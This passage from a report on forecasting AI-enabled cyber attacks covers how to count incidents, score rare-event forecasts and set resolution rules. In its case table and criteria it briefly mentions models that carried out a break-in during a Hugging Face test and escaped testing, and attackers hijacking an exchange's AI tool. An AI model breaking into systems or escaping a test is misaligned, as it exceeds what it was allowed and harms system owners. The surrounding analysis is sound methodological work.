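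The OECD monitor also includes cases in which the victim's AI simply made a mistake. In OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a wallet maker's AI review missed the flaw that thieves later used. In OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), a coding assistant helped add a malicious software package to a product. All these cases involve AI, but few of them clearly involve attackers' substantial use of it:

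| Case in 2026 | What the AI did | Attackers' substantial use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million cryptocurrency theft | Wrote malware and built fake sites for the attackers | Yes |
| Binance | Helped attackers after they hijacked it | Disputed |
| Malicious package in a trading agent | Helped the victim install malware | No |
| $100 million bitcoin theft | Missed a flaw for the victim | No |
| Hugging Face | Carried out the break-in during a test | No human attacker |

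Counting every row would give a total five times as high as counting only the first. Databases are useful for finding candidate events, but a person still has to check each case against the forecast's definition.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can prevent the attack it predicts, as may have happened with the PHP flaws. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that attackers will cut off a city's water if nobody acts. The utility then fixes a flaw, which lowers the chance to 10%. Over many such warnings, only one in ten would come true, and the forecaster would seem alarmist. The 40% forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.09 for someone who predicted the utility's response and forecast 10%.

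The forecaster can avoid this by publishing one number for a world in which nobody acts and another that allows for the likely response. Only the second can be scored in the ordinary way, because the first describes a world that did not occur. The RAND rules fit the second kind, because blocked attacks and purely defensive shutdowns did not count towards a yes.

The first number is harder to check, but looking at what happened to organisations that ignored the warning can help to distinguish a prevented attack from a false alarm. If 9,000 of 10,000 organisations install a patch and the threat is serious, attackers might break into 5% of the remaining 1,000, or 50. If it was a false alarm, there might be one break-in or none. Finding 40 break-ins would strongly suggest that the patch had protected the organisations that installed it. Finding none would point towards a false alarm but not prove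 it, since attackers may drop a campaign when most targets are no longer vulnerable.

Failed attempts are more direct evidence. The attack on Poland's grid did not cause the feared power cut, but a warning that Russia would try was still right. Logs of blocked attacks and traffic to decoy servers can show smaller attempts. Seized computers or court evidence may eventually reveal what attackers had planned, though often too late for a quarterly review.

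This kind of evidence works best for attacks on many similar targets. A warning that a state is preparing to attack one particular power company has no comparison group. If there is also no sign of an attempt, nobody knows whether the warning was right.

### How little five quiet years prove

Even if everyone agrees on what happened, it takes a very long record to check whether forecasts of rare attacks were right. Suppose an analyst gives a severe attack a 5% chance in each quarter for five years, which makes twenty forecasts. If the quarters are independent, the chance of seeing no attack in those five years is 36% (0.95^20) if the true quarterly figure is 5%, and 12% (0.90^20) if it is 10%.

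| Attacks in 20 quarters | If the true chance is 5% | If the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| One | 38% | 27% |
| Two | 19% | 29% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

Five quiet years are therefore only about three times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible would now be 75% sure of the lower one, which is weak grounds for halving a security budget.

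Brier scores do not help much either. An analyst who always says 5% gets a better average score than one who always says 10% if fewer than two attacks occur in the twenty quarters. If the true chance is 10% a quarter, the analyst who says 5% still has a 39% chance of scoring better after five years.

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that quarters are independent. Neighbouring quarters share attackers, models and defences, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty unrelated trials would.

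Differences in forecasting skill become clear much sooner when there are many events to forecast. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 world events over two years. These were enough forecasts to show clear differences between individuals, which were surprisingly consistent over time. In the example above, 200 independent questions would reduce the chance that the wrong analyst comes out ahead from 39% to about 9%.

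### Scoring an intelligence agency

Mandel and Barnes (2014) showed in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that government analysts make enough forecasts for such a test. They reviewed almost seven years of reports by fifteen Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts, such as a forecast that a country was very unlikely to start a war in the next six months. In internal drafts, the analysts had rated the likelihood of 1,943 of these on a scale from 0 to 10. Outside experts then established what had happened.

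The forecasts were accurate. Of the 1,514 in the main analysis, 94% gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, whereas giving every event the same overall average probability would have scored 0.240. Forecasts looking less than six months ahead and those looking six months to a year ahead were about equally good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

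The analysts' main fault was too much caution. Events they put at 75% happened more often than that, and Mandel and Barnes found that changing 75% to 90%, and 25% to 10%, would have brought the forecasts much closer to how often the events happened. The analysts were most cautious on hard and important subjects. If the NCSC's analysts are similar, events they call "highly likely" would happen more than 80–90% of the time. However, Mandel and Barnes advise against applying their correction to another agency without first studying its record.

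This study does not quite prove that forecasts made only in words can be scored, because the drafts contained numbers. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, comes closer because it translated 2,013 forecasts from terms such as "likely" into numbers. It again found the forecasts very well calibrated but too cautious. The prominent key judgements were as accurate as the other forecasts.

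Anyone translating a forecast's wording into probabilities should use a fixed table, as the British yardstick allows. *Too soon to tell* criticises a study that compared intelligence reports with a prediction market by asking readers what probabilities the reports implied. The readers' answers closely followed their own opinions about the events, so the study may have measured the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

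About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities in the Canadian study had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too vague. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main analysis. When they included them with partial credit, the average score worsened only to 0.090. Another 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. Treating those as 50% gave a score of 0.097.

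The good results do not show that analysts can forecast rare cyber attacks. A baseline score of 0.240 means that the forecast events happened roughly 40% or 60% of the time. For events that happen 5% of the time, always answering 5% scores 0.0475, so the Canadians' score of 0.074, which was excellent on their questions, would be poor on these.

### What would make forecasts easier to check

The most promising remedy is to forecast more frequent events that lead up to the rare one. The starting estimate for the illustrative question was about 36 serious outages a year, from any cause, multiplied by the share in which AI did much of the work. Forecasters can predict and check each factor separately. One year of data would usually be enough to tell whether the expected number of outages was 36 or 18. Measuring the AI share depends on investigators publishing what they find, but forecasters could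 measure it across all investigated break-ins, which are far more common than day-long outages.

A proxy is useful only while it tracks the harm, and CVE totals stopped tracking it in 2026. Forecasts of confirmed break-ins at hospitals and utilities are closer to what matters, but there are fewer of them.

Asking many related questions also produces more outcomes, but they add less information than their number suggests. If a platform asks about outages of 2, 24 and 72 hours in several countries and industries, one large attack could turn most of the answers to yes at once. Correlated outcomes limit the value of extra questions just as shared errors limit the value of extra forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes, twenty questions provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Questions about different attackers, methods and months add more information than variations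 on one event.

Fixed definitions take little effort to use and make results comparable from one quarter to the next, but they go out of date. A definition of "AI-enabled" that was strict in 2025 may cover nearly every attack by 2028. When that happens, it is better to use the old and new definitions side by side for a year than to change the old one, because comparing the two counts shows how much of any rise comes from the change in definition.

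Independent judges matter most for rare events, where a few false positives can make up a large share of the events recorded. Suppose that 3% of windows contain a qualifying attack, and that a judge recognises 90% of these but wrongly reports one in 2% of the other windows. The recorded rate would be 4.6%, and 42% of the recorded attacks would be false positives. If three judges made errors independently and the majority decided, the false positive rate would fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

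In the Canadian study, the two experts who checked outcomes agreed on 90% of a shared sample of 50, so some disagreement is normal even among specialists. *Better Together* studied a related task, with fifteen people rating the reasoning in 64 analytical reports. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, and the study recommends using groups of at least three raters. Even a large group's judgments are not independent if everyone relies on the same misleading news story.

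Publishing every forecast, with its date, prevents forecasters from choosing which ones to be judged on. Someone who makes twenty independent, alarming predictions, each with a 10% chance, has an 88% chance of being right at least once, and can seem prescient by advertising only the successes. The record should also include each revision, because otherwise a forecaster could be judged on a cautious figure from the last day instead of a bold one from the first. Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom keep a record of how accurate their forecasts were, partly because they don't routinely track outcomes and perhaps because they fear the results.

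For an agency that could adopt only two of these remedies, publication and frequent proxy events would be the best choice. Good definitions and judges make each outcome more reliable, but they cannot compensate for having only a few outcomes or a selected set of them.

### Resolution criteria for the illustrative question

The question is whether an attack publicly attributed to substantial use of AI by attackers will interrupt an essential service in the UK or US for at least 24 hours. The following criteria would make this answerable for both January to March 2027 and the whole year. Other thresholds could be chosen, but they should be fixed before the first window opens.

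| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Attack | People deliberately break into or disrupt a system without permission. Models that escape from a test do not count unless someone directed them at the victim. |
| Substantial use of AI | AI found the flaw, wrote the working exploit, moved through the network or triggered the disruption, without step-by-step human direction. It does not matter who owned the AI. Phishing text, translation and ordinary coding help do not count. |
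| Publicly attributed | The victim, a government agency, the AI's developer or a security firm that investigated the attack says in public which of these steps AI carried out. A press label is not enough. |
| Essential service | Electricity, gas, water, hospital care, emergency calls, telecommunications, public transport or bank payments, for an area or institution that normally serves at least 10,000 people. |
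| Interruption | Most users cannot get the service for 24 hours in a row. Shutdowns to contain an intruder count, but precautionary shutdowns without an intrusion do not. |
| Dates | The interruption starts within the window. Evidence can arrive up to six months after the window ends. |
| Decision | Three judges with no stake in the forecast vote separately and publish their reasons. |

These rules settle most of the year's disputed cases without an argument about AI. The Binance case would be a "no" because a cryptocurrency exchange is not on the list of services, and the Hugging Face case would be a "no" because nobody directed the models at it.

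A hospital outage could still be hard to judge if attackers hijacked the hospital's own AI tool, as happened at Binance. The outage would count if investigators said the tool had moved the attackers through the network without step-by-step direction. If they said only that the attackers "used" the tool, the judges should answer "no" and record the case as unclear. Anyone scoring the forecasts could then calculate the results both ways, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the fifth of their forecasts that had ambiguous outcomes.

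The judges would give a provisional answer for the first quarter on 1 April 2027 and a final one after 30 September, six months after the quarter ends. The final answer for the whole year would come after 30 June 2028, also six months after the period ends. That wait would have been long enough for Anthropic's April cases to come to light. A case that came to light later would be counted in the base rate for the next forecast but wouldn't change the old score.
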